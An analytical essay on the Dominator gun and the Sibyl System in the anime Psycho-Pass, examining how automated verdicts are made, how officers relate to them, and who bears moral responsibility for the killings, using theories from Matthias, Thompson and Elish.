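# The Dominator and automated enforcement in Gen Urobuchi's Psycho-Pass

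## How the Dominator reads, judges and fires

*Psycho-Pass* is a Japanese animated crime series about police officers whose guns fire only when a central network authorizes them. Production I.G made the series, and Fuji TV broadcast the 22 episodes of the first season between October 2012 and March 2013. Naoyoshi Shiotani directed, with Katsuyuki Motohiro as chief director. The story opens in 2112, in a Japan that has closed itself off from other countries and has very little crime. Gen Urobuchi created the series and led the writing of the first season. Makoto Fukami shared the scripts, and Aya Takaha worked on episode 12. Urobuchi and Fukami then wrote the 2015 film together, as Clements reported in *Jonathan Clements asks* (2016). Other writers led the later seasons, beginning with Tow Ubukata, who discussed the second season (2014) in Anime News Network's *Tow Ubukata* (2015). A scene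 from 2014 or 2019 can therefore show how the fictional world works, but it is poor evidence of what Urobuchi intended.

### Sibyl and its scores

In the series, a network called the Sibyl System runs Japan. Its scanners in streets, factories and shop entrances read the mental state of whoever passes. Sibyl turns the readings into a constantly updated record of each person, called the Psycho-Pass, which holds two measurements, a graph of how those measurements have changed, and a short social profile. According to the fan-written Psycho-Pass Wiki, this record affects a person's schooling, career and chances of promotion, as well as their dealings with the police.

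One of the two measurements is the Hue, a colour that stands for stress. A healthy Hue is clear and pale, and it "clouds" as it worsens. In episode 2, the protagonist, a young police officer named Akane Tsunemori, wakes up to a holographic assistant that congratulates her on her powder-blue Hue. People whose Hue clouds take supplements, go to counselling or ask for medication, as they might for high blood pressure.

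The police care more about the other measurement, the Crime Coefficient. It works as an index with cut-off points, which Sibyl derives from stress and other biological signs. *Emancipation in postmodernity* (Nakamura, 2017) describes it as the probability that a citizen will commit crimes, but it can't be a probability in the strict sense because the characters' readings run from 0 to 899. Sibyl treats this reading of a person's current state of mind as a forecast of what the person will do.

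Anyone with a Crime Coefficient of 100 or above counts as a latent criminal, whether or not they have committed a crime. Most live in isolation facilities, in padded cells that release sedating gas if their reading worsens. A few leave confinement to work for the police as Enforcers under Inspectors, who are officers with a clear Psycho-Pass.

The score can rise quickly. Nobuo Okura, the first man the police hunt in the series, has a Crime Coefficient of 126.3 at the start of the episode, 193.6 when an Enforcer first aims at him and more than 300 when another Enforcer kills him, according to the Psycho-Pass Wiki's page on episode 1, *Crime Coefficient*. Okura tells his hostage that he had lived by the rules until a scanner flagged him, and that with no hope of a job or marriage he might as well take what he wants. If he is telling the truth, being flagged helped lead him to commit the crime.

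Late in the season, the series reveals that Sibyl is a computer built around what SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass* calls an "aggregate of human brains". The brains, which produce everyone's score, come from criminally asymptomatic people, the rare people whose own Crime Coefficient stays low whatever they do. One belongs to Kozaburo Toma, the culprit in a series of murders that the police had never solved. Sibyl defends the arrangement by claiming that the sociopathy of such people makes up for weaknesses in the system.

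### One shot from grip to trigger

The gun's full Japanese name translates as "Dominator Portable Psychological Diagnosis and Suppression System", and a shot follows that order, diagnosis first. The series shows little of the engineering, as Nakamura points out, but the sequence on screen is consistent. The Psycho-Pass Wiki sets out most of it:

1. The officer grips the gun, which checks the holder's identity and connects wirelessly to Sibyl. Without a registered holder it is useless: in episode 1 an Enforcer pushes his Dominator towards Okura, who tries to fire it and cannot. Without the connection it is normally useless too, and in episode 3 the police lose the use of their guns inside a factory that has no link to outside networks. Sibyl can also shut out an officer whose own Psycho-Pass has clouded too far.
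2. The officer aims. A scanner in the gun reads the target's Psycho-Pass continuously.
3. The gun sends the data to Sibyl, which calculates the Crime Coefficient.
4. A synthetic voice tells the user the verdict and the mode. Nobody else can hear it. Before a stunning shot it adds, "Please aim calmly and subdue the target."
5. The gun sets itself to that mode. For a lethal shot its lower half swivels and slides into a new shape, which takes a few seconds.
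6. The officer pulls the trigger, or doesn't.

The officer picks the target and pulls the trigger, and Sibyl handles everything in between. It gives the officer its verdict as a number and an instruction, without reasons.

Four outcomes are possible, following the bands that the Psycho-Pass Wiki lists:

| Crime Coefficient | What the verdict means | What the Dominator does |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Not a target | Trigger stays locked |
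| 100 to 299 | Latent criminal | Non-Lethal Paralyzer: stuns |
| 300 and over | Serious threat to society | Lethal Eliminator: kills |
| None, because the target is a machine or armour | A "Threat Status" such as A+ | Destroy Decomposer: obliterates |

Lethal Eliminator makes the part of the body it hits swell until it bursts. Destroy Decomposer is meant for drones, large vehicles and armoured targets, and a Dominator can fire it three times at most. It also works on flesh and leaves nothing behind. In the 2019 film trilogy *Sinners of the System*, the police use it to destroy a suicide bomber along with the bomb.

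### Readings of 80, 160 and 310

If an officer aims at someone whose reading is 80, the trigger stays locked. The officer cannot release it even after watching the person commit a crime a minute earlier, because the gun has no way to take in testimony. The murderer Shogo Makishima, who is criminally asymptomatic, is the extreme case. The officer can make the arrest by hand, find an ordinary weapon, or keep aiming in case the reading climbs. The last option is troubling because stress raises the score, so an officer can make the gun work by frightening the target.

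The lock is a policy, not a hardware limit, and an officer can get an exception only from Sibyl. In episode 21, Sibyl agrees to leave Tsunemori's gun in stunning mode with the safety off, whatever the target's reading.

At a Crime Coefficient of 160, the trigger unlocks and the gun will stun. The officer can shoot, or hold fire and try to talk the person down. The officer cannot make the shot lethal, which protects the target, but also cannot clear anyone. A person spared by one officer is still a latent criminal, and the next officer can still stun them, as happens to the hostage in episode 1. Stunning can also fail, as it does on Okura, who has taken stimulants.

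At 310, the gun has changed shape and can no longer stun. According to the wiki, it returns to its milder mode only if the officer lets go of it, the threat has been out of the sensor's view for a few seconds, or Sibyl withdraws the officer's permission to use it. The officer can still refuse to fire or choose where to aim. A hit on the torso is nearly always fatal, while a hit on an arm or leg destroys the limb but may leave the person alive.

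A person with a reading of 299 is stunned and taken into custody, while a person a point or two higher dies on the spot, even though readings can change by much more than that in a short time. Okura's rises by more than a hundred points within a single operation. Some of the police are close to the lethal band themselves. Late in the season, the Enforcer Shinya Kogami has a reading of 265.8, about 34 points below it.

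### Rikako Oryo and the missing trial

In episode 8, Rikako Oryo, a pupil at a girls' boarding school, has murdered fellow pupils and arranged their bodies as works of art. Kogami works out that the killer is someone inside the school, confronts her and aims his Dominator. Her reading is 472.3, according to the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *And Then, Silence*, and the gun switches to its lethal mode. A teacher protests that she is a minor. Another Enforcer replies that "we don't have juvenile law these days", a line that Hamrouni (2024), in *Totalitarian Algorithms and Algorithmic Totalitarianism in George Orwell’s Nineteen Eighty-Four*, takes as the key to the scene. Age does not affect the calculation, and Shusei Kagari, an Enforcer in the same unit, has been labelled a latent criminal since childhood.

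Oryo is guilty, and Kogami has identified her from evidence that could go before a court. But there is no trial, and the evidence plays no part in the verdict. The gun would authorise the same shot against a girl with the same reading who had hurt nobody. Hamrouni argues that the series has no judiciary and leaves justice to the weapon. According to Anime News Network's *Psycho-Pass 3*, a review of one third-season episode, court trials no longer exist in this world, and neither does the plea of self-defence. That season is not Urobuchi's work, but the line about juvenile law supports the same conclusion.

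Oryo escapes the Dominator when the teacher gets in Kogami's way, but a hunter working with Makishima kills her soon afterwards. There is no hearing or appeal, so only a bystander's physical interference delays the sentence.

### Are the deaths meant to be seen?

Drawing on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, Hamrouni interprets the exploding bodies as public executions. Foucault described the torture and execution of earlier centuries as ceremonies in which a ruler displayed power on the body of the condemned, with deliberately more cruelty than the killing required. Hamrouni finds the same excess in Lethal Eliminator, which leaves blood and fragments "for everyone to see and fear", and in penalties out of proportion to the offence. Playing the guitar without permission or turning down the career that Sibyl has picked can raise a person's score.

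This view has some merit. Police who needed only to stop a dangerous person would not need a gun that bursts the body. The failure of the stunning shot on Okura explains why they carry a lethal mode, but not why it kills in this way.

As an account of how the regime rules, though, the argument fits poorly with Hamrouni's own insistence that a spectacle needs an audience, the larger the better. Okura dies at night in a derelict district, in front of only his hostage and a few officers. Nakamura observes that many of the season's crime scenes lie in places the scanners do not cover, such as ruined quarters and an abandoned subway line, and that violence rarely appears on ordinary streets. Officers questioning the public on those streets wear cute holograms to avoid scaring people. The Dominator speaks its sentence only to the shooter, so onlookers cannot hear it as the crowd at a public execution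 could, and its most destructive mode leaves no body for them to see.

The stunning mode is a bigger difficulty. Hamrouni writes that the system doesn't intend to rehabilitate anyone and offers no punishment except death. But targets who score between 100 and 299 are stunned, and by Hamrouni's own description they then go to a rehabilitation facility if Sibyl still sees a use for them. Conditions there are grim, and some inmates never leave, but a regime that wanted only corpses on display would not build such places. According to the wiki, the trigger lock is meant to prevent innocent victims and abuse by officers. That deserves some suspicion, since "innocent" here only means scoring under 100. Still, the lock does stop police from shooting most of the population, and a weapon of terror would hardly need one.

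A speech in episode 13 fits the evidence better. Joshu Kasei, the chief of the police bureau, tells an Inspector who has reported a fault that perfect functioning matters less than whether "people continue to trust that it is perfect". She warns that if officers doubt the Dominator, citizens will come to doubt the whole order. Kasei wants the public to see a system that never hesitates or errs. Hamrouni's reading works better for the series' viewers, who see every death in close-up, as Hamrouni also points out.

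### What Urobuchi said he was doing

Nakamura, citing Japanese sources from 2012 and 2013, reports that Urobuchi started out wanting to create the world of the American science fiction writer Philip K. Dick in animation. Urobuchi's own remarks do not describe a reign of terror either. The obvious model for the series is Dick's 1956 story "The Minority Report", which the article *Mindless happiness* also identifies as a source. In the story, three clairvoyant mutants foresee crimes, and police arrest the culprits before they act.

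Dick's mutants foresee a particular crime, so the accused at least has a prediction to dispute. Urobuchi's Dominator instead acts on a number from Sibyl that isn't tied to any victim, date or deed, and it is hard to see how anyone could dispute it.

Urobuchi also said that the series was about a world where "people are saved by the control and become happy", and was not a critique of a controlled society. This remark is known only through Nakamura's English translation from a 2012 piece by Sudo, so the exact wording may not be reliable. Motohiro made a similar comment that year, also in Nakamura's translation, saying that control by numbers in this society is not stressful "but rather utopian". Elsewhere he compared the setting to a cross between Google and Disneyland. Two senior members of the production described it in much the same way, which is decent evidence that they meant it, even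 though they had a new programme to promote.

Clements, without giving a source, quotes Urobuchi as calling Sibyl's society a utopia where people become happy "by putting a lid on knowledge", and as saying that those who devote themselves to knowledge end up as criminals or drop-outs. In an English-language interview, *Gen Urobuchi*, Kemps (2014) asked how Makishima would fare in the present day. Urobuchi thought Makishima could find happiness and freedom, and added that "fear" in the world was one of the most important themes of *Psycho-Pass*. He linked that fear to Makishima's feeling of being out of place but did not explain it further.

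These statements are compatible if most people really are happy and others suffer for it. Urobuchi suggested as much in the rest of his 2012 remark, saying that a world saved by control still produces distortions, which is why the story needs old-fashioned detectives.

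## Inspectors, Enforcers and who answers for a shot

The detectives in *Psycho-Pass* are either Inspectors, who command, or Enforcers, who do most of the hunting. Both carry Dominators. The first season follows Division 1 of the Public Safety Bureau, which starts with four Enforcers and two Inspectors, Nobuchika Ginoza and the newly arrived Akane Tsunemori.

### Shepherds and hounds

An Inspector is a career officer who must keep a clear Psycho-Pass. Tsunemori was the top student at the police academy. According to a forum review, *Pyscho-Pass S01E01*, Sibyl had rated her suitable for jobs at thirteen ministries and agencies and six companies.

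An Enforcer is a latent criminal whom Sibyl considers fit for police work. Sanchez (2018) points out in *Psychiatric Disability, the Human Monster, and the World of Psycho-Pass* that confined latent criminals rarely improve enough to go home, so this job is their only realistic way out. Shusei Kagari, whom Sibyl flagged when he was five, had to choose between the job and a cell. Enforcers live in the Bureau's compound and can leave it only with an Inspector.

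In the field, Inspectors divide the teams, approve shots and write the reports. When Kagari finds Okura, the hostage-taker of episode 1, he asks Ginoza for permission to fire. Inspectors sometimes shoot too, and Ginoza finally stuns the hostage, Chika Shimazu.

Before that operation, Ginoza tells Tsunemori not to think of the Enforcers as human beings like the two of them. He calls them "hunting dogs", beasts the Bureau releases only to flush out their own kind, and adds that they will be her subordinates. The Bureau's call signs reflect the same idea. The Enforcer Shinya Kogami was "Shepherd 2" when he was an Inspector, a name that Moe Sucks' *PSYCHO-PASS Ep. 6* (2012) calls patronising. Ginoza has a private reason for his contempt, since one of the Enforcers, the former detective Tomomi Masaoka, is his father.

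Officers have to think like criminals to catch them, and Aparisi-França notes in *No Rest for the Wicked* (2020) that this gradually pushes Inspectors towards becoming latent criminals. Enforcers have already lost their clear record, so the Bureau can give them work that would spoil an Inspector's record.

On Tsunemori's first night, Kogami tells her, "The one who's responsible for our actions is you, the Inspector," according to the Psycho-Pass Wiki's transcript, and says she should shoot him if she objects to his methods. Her Dominator will work on any Enforcer because an Enforcer's Crime Coefficient is over 100. Later that night she points it at Masaoka and sees a reading above 120. If an Enforcer aims at an Inspector with a clear Psycho-Pass, the trigger locks. The Inspector cannot choose how severe the shot will be, so an Enforcer whose coefficient had reached 300 would die if shot.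 Before the episode ends, Tsunemori does shoot Kogami, stunning him as he aims at Shimazu.

Kogami's career shows how an Inspector can become an Enforcer. He was an Inspector when Mitsuru Sasayama, an Enforcer under his command, got close to the man behind a series of murders and died the same way as the victims. Kogami kept working on the case instead of seeking therapy. His Crime Coefficient rose, and Sibyl demoted him. In episode 8 he takes Tsunemori to a correctional facility and tells her that he will end up there, "never allowed to leave", once she or Ginoza decides he is no longer useful. An Inspector can therefore end an Enforcer's partial freedom as well as shoot him. Lost in Anime's *Psycho-Pass 08* (2012) singled out the scene because Kogami describes his future without any bitterness.

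### Cause, duty and blame

Kogami tells Tsunemori that she is responsible, a word with several meanings. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann separate three of them with the example of a scientist handling a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles and breaks the tube, she has caused her colleagues' deaths, but nobody would condemn her. If she drops it on purpose, she also deserves blame, meaning that others would be right to resent or punish her. Her job also gives her a duty to keep the laboratory safe, whether or not anything breaks.

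Kogami shot and killed Okura with Sibyl's authorization. Tsunemori held the duty as the Inspector at the scene. Kogami's remark establishes this, but not who would deserve blame if the killing were wrong.

Shimazu provides a harder case than Okura because she had done nothing. Her reading went from 110 to 162.9, and then to over 300 when Kogami aimed at her. Suppose that Tsunemori had not stepped in and Kogami had killed her. No character argues in so many words that nobody would deserve blame, but an argument can be built from how the police work:

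1. People deserve blame for a death only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The officer knows only a number and an instruction, and does not choose between stunning and killing.
3. Sibyl makes the judgment and sets the severity, but Sibyl answers to no one.
4. So nobody deserves the blame.

The requirement of knowledge and control has good philosophical support. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that agents are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. His example is a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth with poor visibility and a 20-minute signal delay. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame the technician.

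Lauwaert and Oimann accept that responsibility requires knowledge but deny that it requires control at the moment of harm. A driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist could not control the car, but knew of the risk and chose to drive. They also compare the users of autonomous weapons to an army officer who arms a child soldier. The officer can't control whom the child kills, yet most people would hold the officer responsible. This reasoning counts against Tsunemori more than against Kogami. She chose the police over other careers, and an Inspector who sends out armed Enforcers knows what may follow. Kogami made a similar choice when he first joined, but now that he is an Enforcer, the alternative to serving is a cell.

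Officers often know more than a person's score. Kogami could hear Tsunemori shouting that Shimazu was the victim. Even without her warning, any experienced officer knows that fear raises a person's score. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), the political theorist Dennis Thompson sensibly argues that some patterns of fault are so common that any competent official should anticipate them and take precautions. Giving a terrified hostage a killer's score is a fault of that kind.

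An officer can decline to fire, and Sibyl cannot make an ordinary Dominator kill anyone until a human pulls the trigger. This is the biggest problem for the argument that officers are not to blame because they do not choose the severity. Someone who can prevent a death by doing nothing has enough control to deserve blame for causing it. If one officer declined, another might fire instead, but that would be the second officer's decision and would not excuse the first for firing.

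An Enforcer could reply that refusing isn't a free choice. Thompson treats compulsion as an excuse, and Kogami's remark about the facility shows what an Enforcer stands to lose. Aparisi-França acknowledges that the police fear death if they seem disloyal, but insists that following orders does not excuse brutality. Fear can reduce the blame without removing it. Fear is also a weak excuse in Kogami's case, because that night the Inspector with power over him was ordering him not to shoot.

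The remaining candidate for blame is Sibyl. No court or minister can call it to account in the first season, but this does not make it blameless. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that present machines can't be responsible because praise and punishment cannot affect them. Sibyl, however, consists of living human brains that bargain, keep secrets and defend their decisions. It is less clear whether blame can affect people selected partly for their lack of ordinary feeling, but they know what they are doing. They would deserve most of the blame for Shimazu's death, and Kogami would deserve some for firing when he could see who she was. The argument therefore shows only that nobody could make Sibyl answer for the death, not that nobody would deserve blame.

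### Three theories of missing or misplaced blame

Matthias, Thompson and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish each named a way in which blame can fail to reach the right person.

Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for learning machines, which change their own rules while they operate, so their makers can't predict them and their users can't control them. In some cases, he argues, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, and blaming anyone would be unjust. His examples include a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor and a program that wrongly diagnoses cancer. Like the users of such machines, an Enforcer can't predict or correct the Dominator's reading. But there are people to blame for each shot, because a person fires it and human brains produce the verdict.

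Matthias also considers having a human expert check every diagnosis. He dismisses the idea because the program is meant for places without experts, and nobody would need it if experts were available. The Bureau does place a person beside the machine every time, but gives that person no reasons or evidence to check.

The problem of many hands can arise without a machine. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described how hard it is to hold any one official responsible when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways. Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the problem with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had left the doors open, another had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were to blame, and it was hard to work out how much blame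 each deserved.

This describes the Bureau as an organization fairly well, since Sibyl scores the target, an Inspector assigns the team and an Enforcer fires. It is less useful for a single killing, because the gun identifies its holder, so everyone can know who fired, and Sibyl decides far more than the other contributors. Thompson's remedy would still help, since nobody at the Bureau has the job he wants organizations to create. He would give particular people the duty to monitor the organization's structure and fix its defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect it.

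*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how blame for an accident can land on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Its first example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators shut off pumps that they should have left running, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters.

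Elish's idea fits the Enforcers best. They are closest to the killing, have little say in the verdict, and carry the stigma of violence that others authorize. Aparisi-França similarly argues that Sibyl uses Enforcers for its dirty work and makes others carry the guilt. Kagari's death is almost a textbook case. When he discovers what Sibyl is made of, the Bureau's chief kills him with a Dominator in its most destructive mode, leaving no body. Sibyl then makes it look as if he has run away, so an Enforcer takes the blame and the public keeps trusting the system.

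Elish's idea fits imperfectly because she was writing about accidents. When a Dominator kills someone with a Crime Coefficient over 300, the Bureau considers the gun to have worked properly, so there is no failure to blame on anyone. Formal responsibility also falls on the Inspectors. After the first operation, Tsunemori has to account for what happened, not Kogami.

### What distress costs an officer

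Killing people is distressing, and distress clouds a Hue. An Inspector who broods over a death, or starts to doubt the system that ordered it, may become a latent criminal. If so, the police are likely to lose the Inspectors who feel most responsible for the deaths. Siddiqui (2026), in *Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass*, observes that Enforcers are often more relaxed than Inspectors, who live in fear of their own readings.

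In the first season, Masaoka, who was a detective before Sibyl's time, has a Psycho-Pass that deteriorated because he could not accept Sibyl's absolute judgment. He talks about this in episode 13 with Ginoza, whose own reading has begun to rise as he questions the system. Random Curiosity's *Invitation from the Abyss*, a review of that episode, suggests that Sibyl may have a built-in safeguard that raises the score of anyone who doubts it. The episode doesn't require that explanation, since doubting the institution that decides your whole life is stressful, and the stress alone would raise the score.

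Ginoza's final demotion and Kogami's demotion are not clear evidence about guilt. Ginoza loses an arm and watches his father die saving him from Makishima's dynamite, so grief and injury would explain his clouded record at least as well as doubt. Kogami broke down over a murdered colleague and a wish for revenge, and there is no sign that he regretted shooting anyone. Joji Saiga, a psychologist, used to teach investigators how criminals think, and some of his students' Crime Coefficients rose as a result. These cases show doubt, grief and understanding harming officers' scores. None involves an Inspector who loses rank through remorse over a Dominator killing, so that part of the idea is an inference from how the score works.

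Tsunemori is the main counterexample. Makishima murders her friend Yuki in front of her while her Dominator will not fire at him, and she later relives the memory so the police can get a picture of his face. Her Crime Coefficient jumps, then quickly recovers. Anime News Network describes her as "not criminally asymptomatic but remarkably stable". She grieves, objects, and doubts Sibyl more seriously than most of her colleagues, yet stays calm enough to keep her rank, which is a good reason to reject the theory of a safeguard against doubters.

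Her case suggests that the system penalizes lasting distress, whatever its cause. An officer with a conscience can remain an Inspector if it doesn't trouble them for long, but few people can manage that. The scanners cannot distinguish Tsunemori's composure from that of someone who does not care whom they shoot.

### Kamui, Sugo and Bifrost

Tow Ubukata's second season returns to these questions through its antagonist, Kirito Kamui. He was the only survivor of a plane crash, and a pharmaceutical company rebuilt him with parts from 184 dead passengers, including brain tissue from seven people. The scanners assess individuals, so they do not register him. Sibyl is also made up of many people but is exempt from its own rules, and Kamui demands that it submit to the judgment it imposes on everyone else.

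With Tsunemori's help, Kamui points a Dominator at Sibyl itself. According to Aparisi-França, he shoots one of its brains, which belonged to the doctor responsible for his surgery and has a criminal's score. Sibyl then agrees to discard other members with evil pasts and to develop the ability to judge itself. A Dominator also kills Kamui.

Hourigan (2018), in *The symptoms of the just*, reads the first two seasons as a story about whether just law is still possible under such a system. The courts are gone, and legal power has moved into surveillance that coerces people into compliance. This raises the question of who is morally accountable for violence the state calls just when there is no legal doctrine to appeal to. Hourigan also describes Sibyl as a legal formalism, a set of rules applied for their own sake, which has lost its connection to social recognition. Sibyl's legitimacy would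 therefore be threatened if the public recognized what it is.

That reading explains why Kamui's victory is so limited. Sibyl removes some of its members in private, by its own measure, and as Siddiqui notes, drawing on Hourigan, citizens still have no part in the judgment. Anime News Network names Tsunemori as the one who watches the watchers. She makes Sibyl change, but she is sworn to secrecy about its nature and has no formal authority over it, so she is far from the overseer Thompson had in mind.

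Makoto Fukami wrote *Sinners of the System: Case 2* (2019), which follows Teppei Sugo, a military drone pilot who later becomes an Enforcer. During a foreign war, Sugo drops what he believes are aid supplies to his comrades, but the cargo is chemical weapons and kills them all. The people who deceived him deserve the blame, yet when Sugo learns the truth, Siddiqui writes, his grief and guilt add to his Crime Coefficient. This is the franchise's best example of a person being penalized for having a conscience, though the film was made years after Urobuchi's season and the weapon is not a Dominator.

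Sugo had already appeared in the second season, in events set after the bombing. During a hostage crisis, Inspectors from another division order him to shoot anyone with a high reading, and he kills his own Inspector, Risa Aoyanagi, whose Psycho-Pass is no longer clear enough to protect her from Enforcers.

In the third season (2019), by Ubukata, Fukami and Ryo Yoshigami, a secret organization called Bifrost deliberately splits up responsibility. Its leading members, called Congressmen, bet on social and political events and then arrange the outcomes they want. They pass tasks to agents, also called Inspectors, who divide them among civilians. Many of these civilians are vulnerable immigrants, and some have never heard of Bifrost. Each does a small job, barely knowing its purpose, so their Hues do not change and Sibyl detects nothing.

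This method deliberately exploits the problem of many hands, but it works only against a system that looks for guilt in one mind at a time. The civilians can plead ignorance, but the Congressmen intend the whole crime, so investigators who traced the orders back to them could easily decide whom to blame.

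## Whether the officer with the trigger has real control

An officer can always decline to fire a Dominator. That gives the officer a veto, but a person can hold a veto over a machine and still have little say in what happens. For an officer to have real control over a shot, five things need to be true:

- The officer understands the grounds for the verdict.
- The officer has time to think.
- The officer can refuse without suffering for it.
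- The officer's decision can change what happens to the target.
- The officer can act when the machine is wrong in either direction, whether it condemns someone harmless or clears someone dangerous.

Officers in *Psycho-Pass* meet some of these conditions some of the time. They come closest in the hostage rescue of episode 1.

### A hostage with a killer's score

Chika Shimazu is already terrified when Kogami kills her kidnapper, Okura, in front of her. Tsunemori goes to comfort her and notices Masaoka aiming at Shimazu. Shimazu's reading is over 100, so his gun is ready to stun her. Tsunemori tells him there is no need to shoot, and he holds fire. Shimazu screams and falls down the stairs, and Kogami goes after her.

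When Tsunemori catches up, Kogami has his Dominator pointed at Shimazu. Tsunemori orders him to spare her because she is the victim. But Shimazu's reading has passed 300, and the gun changes to its lethal mode. Tsunemori stuns Kogami with her own gun, an act SF Encyclopedia describes as "against protocol". Shimazu begins to calm down once she knows she will live, and her reading drops below the lethal range. Ginoza then arrives and stuns her anyway. According to the Psycho-Pass Wiki, he does so "without question" and tells Tsunemori she will have to report on her handling of the mission.

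Tsunemori saves a life here by preventing a shot that Sibyl has authorized and by changing what the gun measures, which changes the verdict. Fear raises a target's score and reassurance lowers it. Siddiqui notes that Tsunemori also calms other targets until the gun will only stun them.

But Tsunemori never overrules Sibyl. She knows that Shimazu is the victim but has no way to enter that into the gun. Shimazu's reading stays over 100, so Ginoza can still stun her. Even the rescue depends on a Sibyl verdict, since Tsunemori's gun fires at Kogami only because he is a latent criminal. If Ginoza, whose record was clear, had been about to kill Shimazu, Tsunemori's trigger would have locked, and she would have had to grab his arm or stand in the way.

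She has only seconds to decide, but the Dominator has no countdown, and an officer can keep aiming it without firing. Shimazu was no danger to anyone, so the police could have waited without harm. An officer facing an armed man has less time, as any police officer would.

### Makishima and the locked gun

In episode 11, Makishima holds a blade to the throat of Tsunemori's friend Yuki Funahara. Kogami is too badly hurt to follow, so Tsunemori confronts Makishima alone, and her Dominator will not fire. Waiting makes matters worse. Random Curiosity's review of the episode, *「聖者の晩餐」 (Seija no Bansan)*, points out that Makishima's reading appears to fall as he gets closer to killing Yuki.

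Makishima offers Tsunemori a hunting gun and a chance to kill him with it. She fires and misses, and he cuts Yuki's throat. The reviewer suggests that the recoil caught her off guard, because the police hardly ever use gunpowder weapons and she had probably never trained with one. A commenter on the review adds that she would not put down the Dominator, so she didn't have both hands free for the other gun.

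Tsunemori can see the blade, which Sibyl has failed to take into account, but she cannot use her Dominator to act on what she knows. She has only an unfamiliar weapon and her own judgment, and her training has not prepared her to use either. Random Curiosity concludes that the police have shifted the burden of killing onto a computer and are "only slightly above mindless killing machines". That is too harsh on officers who argued over whether to shoot Shimazu, but it fairly describes how the Bureau has equipped them.

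Makishima is a rare case, but technology can produce the same error. In episode 14, a man wears a helmet that copies the low Crime Coefficients of people nearby. He kills a woman in public without setting off an alarm.

An officer can therefore block a shot that Sibyl authorizes but can't fire one that it forbids. A good argument for this arrangement is that neither an angry officer nor a faulty reading can cause a death alone. Most people would rather police sometimes failed to shoot a murderer than had the power to shoot anyone they liked.

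Sibyl's veto is much stronger than an officer's. Its lock applies to every Dominator at once, but an officer who refuses to fire can't stop another officer from firing. When Masaoka spares Shimazu, for example, Ginoza stuns her soon afterwards. The lock also prevents stunning, so Tsunemori cannot knock Makishima out. A system meant only to prevent wrongful killings could lock just the lethal mode and let officers stun anyone. Sibyl can do this, since it makes that exception for Tsunemori in episode 21.

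Officers can still act without the gun. In episode 16, Makishima beats Kogami in a fight and is about to kill him when Tsunemori knocks Makishima out from behind with a helmet. Kogami asks her to finish him off, but she arrests him, as the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Gates of Judgment* recounts. The arrest achieves very little, because Kasei, the Bureau's chief, takes the case away from the police. Sibyl then invites Makishima to become one of its members, but he declines and escapes. Tsunemori can catch a man whom Sibyl has cleared, but she has no say in what happens to him next.

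### What officers know and what refusal costs

Officers get the number without an explanation, and they don't know that human brains produce it. Tsunemori learns this only when Sibyl decides to tell her.

Questioning the system does not give an Inspector much control either. In her episode 13 speech to Ginoza about public trust, Kasei adds that officers are "at the lowest level of the system" and that the public judges the whole by how strictly they perform. Ginoza agrees to resubmit his report on the system's faults, according to Nakamura.

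Kasei's speech comes closest to explaining why people carry the guns. If citizens know Sibyl only through its officers, it needs officers they can see and trust. The same episode apparently raises the alternative of doing without officers, since a viewer's comment under Random Curiosity's *「深淵からの招待」 (Shinen kara no Shoutai)* mentions a line about drones armed with Dominators roaming the city. The need for public trust would explain why Sibyl wants disciplined people in the street, but not why it lets them decide whether to fire.

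The consequences of refusing vary widely between officers. Tsunemori gets a reprimand for the hostage rescue. Kogami, still in hospital after she shot him, encourages her to think she made the right decision, and she hands in her report without regrets. When she later fails to bring Makishima in alive, Sibyl lowers its assessment of her abilities but still calls her value outstanding. Refusing does Tsunemori little harm because she recovers quickly and Sibyl wants to keep her, but an Enforcer who refused could lose his release, and another Inspector's Hue could cloud.

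### When the chief changes the verdict

The Crime Coefficient normally determines the Dominator's mode, but Kasei overrides it twice in the first season. She is an android operated by Sibyl's members, so both times Sibyl is setting aside its own judgment.

This first happens in episode 16, when Kasei kills Kagari. The gun goes into its stunning mode when she aims at him, which is correct for his score, but she forces it into Destroy Decomposer.

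In episode 18, Kasei wants Kogami dead. She finds out that Ginoza has tried to protect him by moving him to another division, so she confronts them and orders Ginoza to shoot. Ginoza's gun measures Kogami at 265.8, enough only to stun him. Kasei interferes with the gun, the reading rises to 329.4, and the gun switches to its lethal mode, according to the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Promises Written in Water*. Tsunemori shoots Kogami first, with her own Dominator set to stun, and he collapses. Tsunemori tells Ginoza that his gun is probably broken.

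That clever remark gives Ginoza an excuse for not firing and lets everyone avoid accusing the chief of attempted murder. It also exposes a serious problem for an officer who wants to understand the grounds for a verdict. Kasei had changed the number on one gun, although Kogami had not become more dangerous in those few seconds. If she had done it out of Ginoza's sight, he would have had no way of knowing. Commenters on Random Curiosity's *「水に書いた約束」 (Mizu ni kai ta Yakusoku)* expected the officers to grow suspicious, since members of two divisions had watched her do it.

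The two scenes also weaken the case for the trigger as a safeguard. Kasei needs Ginoza to fire at Kogami, or at least chooses to use him, which gives Tsunemori a moment to intervene. But Kasei shoots Kagari herself. Because Sibyl can fire a Dominator through Kasei's body, requiring someone to pull the trigger does little to restrain it.

### The bargain over Kogami's life

Kogami leaves the police after that confrontation. In a letter to Tsunemori, he writes that the law cannot judge Makishima and that "my only option is to step outside the law". He builds a revolver from parts in Masaoka's safehouse and sets out to kill Makishima. Sibyl has ordered Kogami's execution but wants Makishima alive because it still hopes to make him a member.

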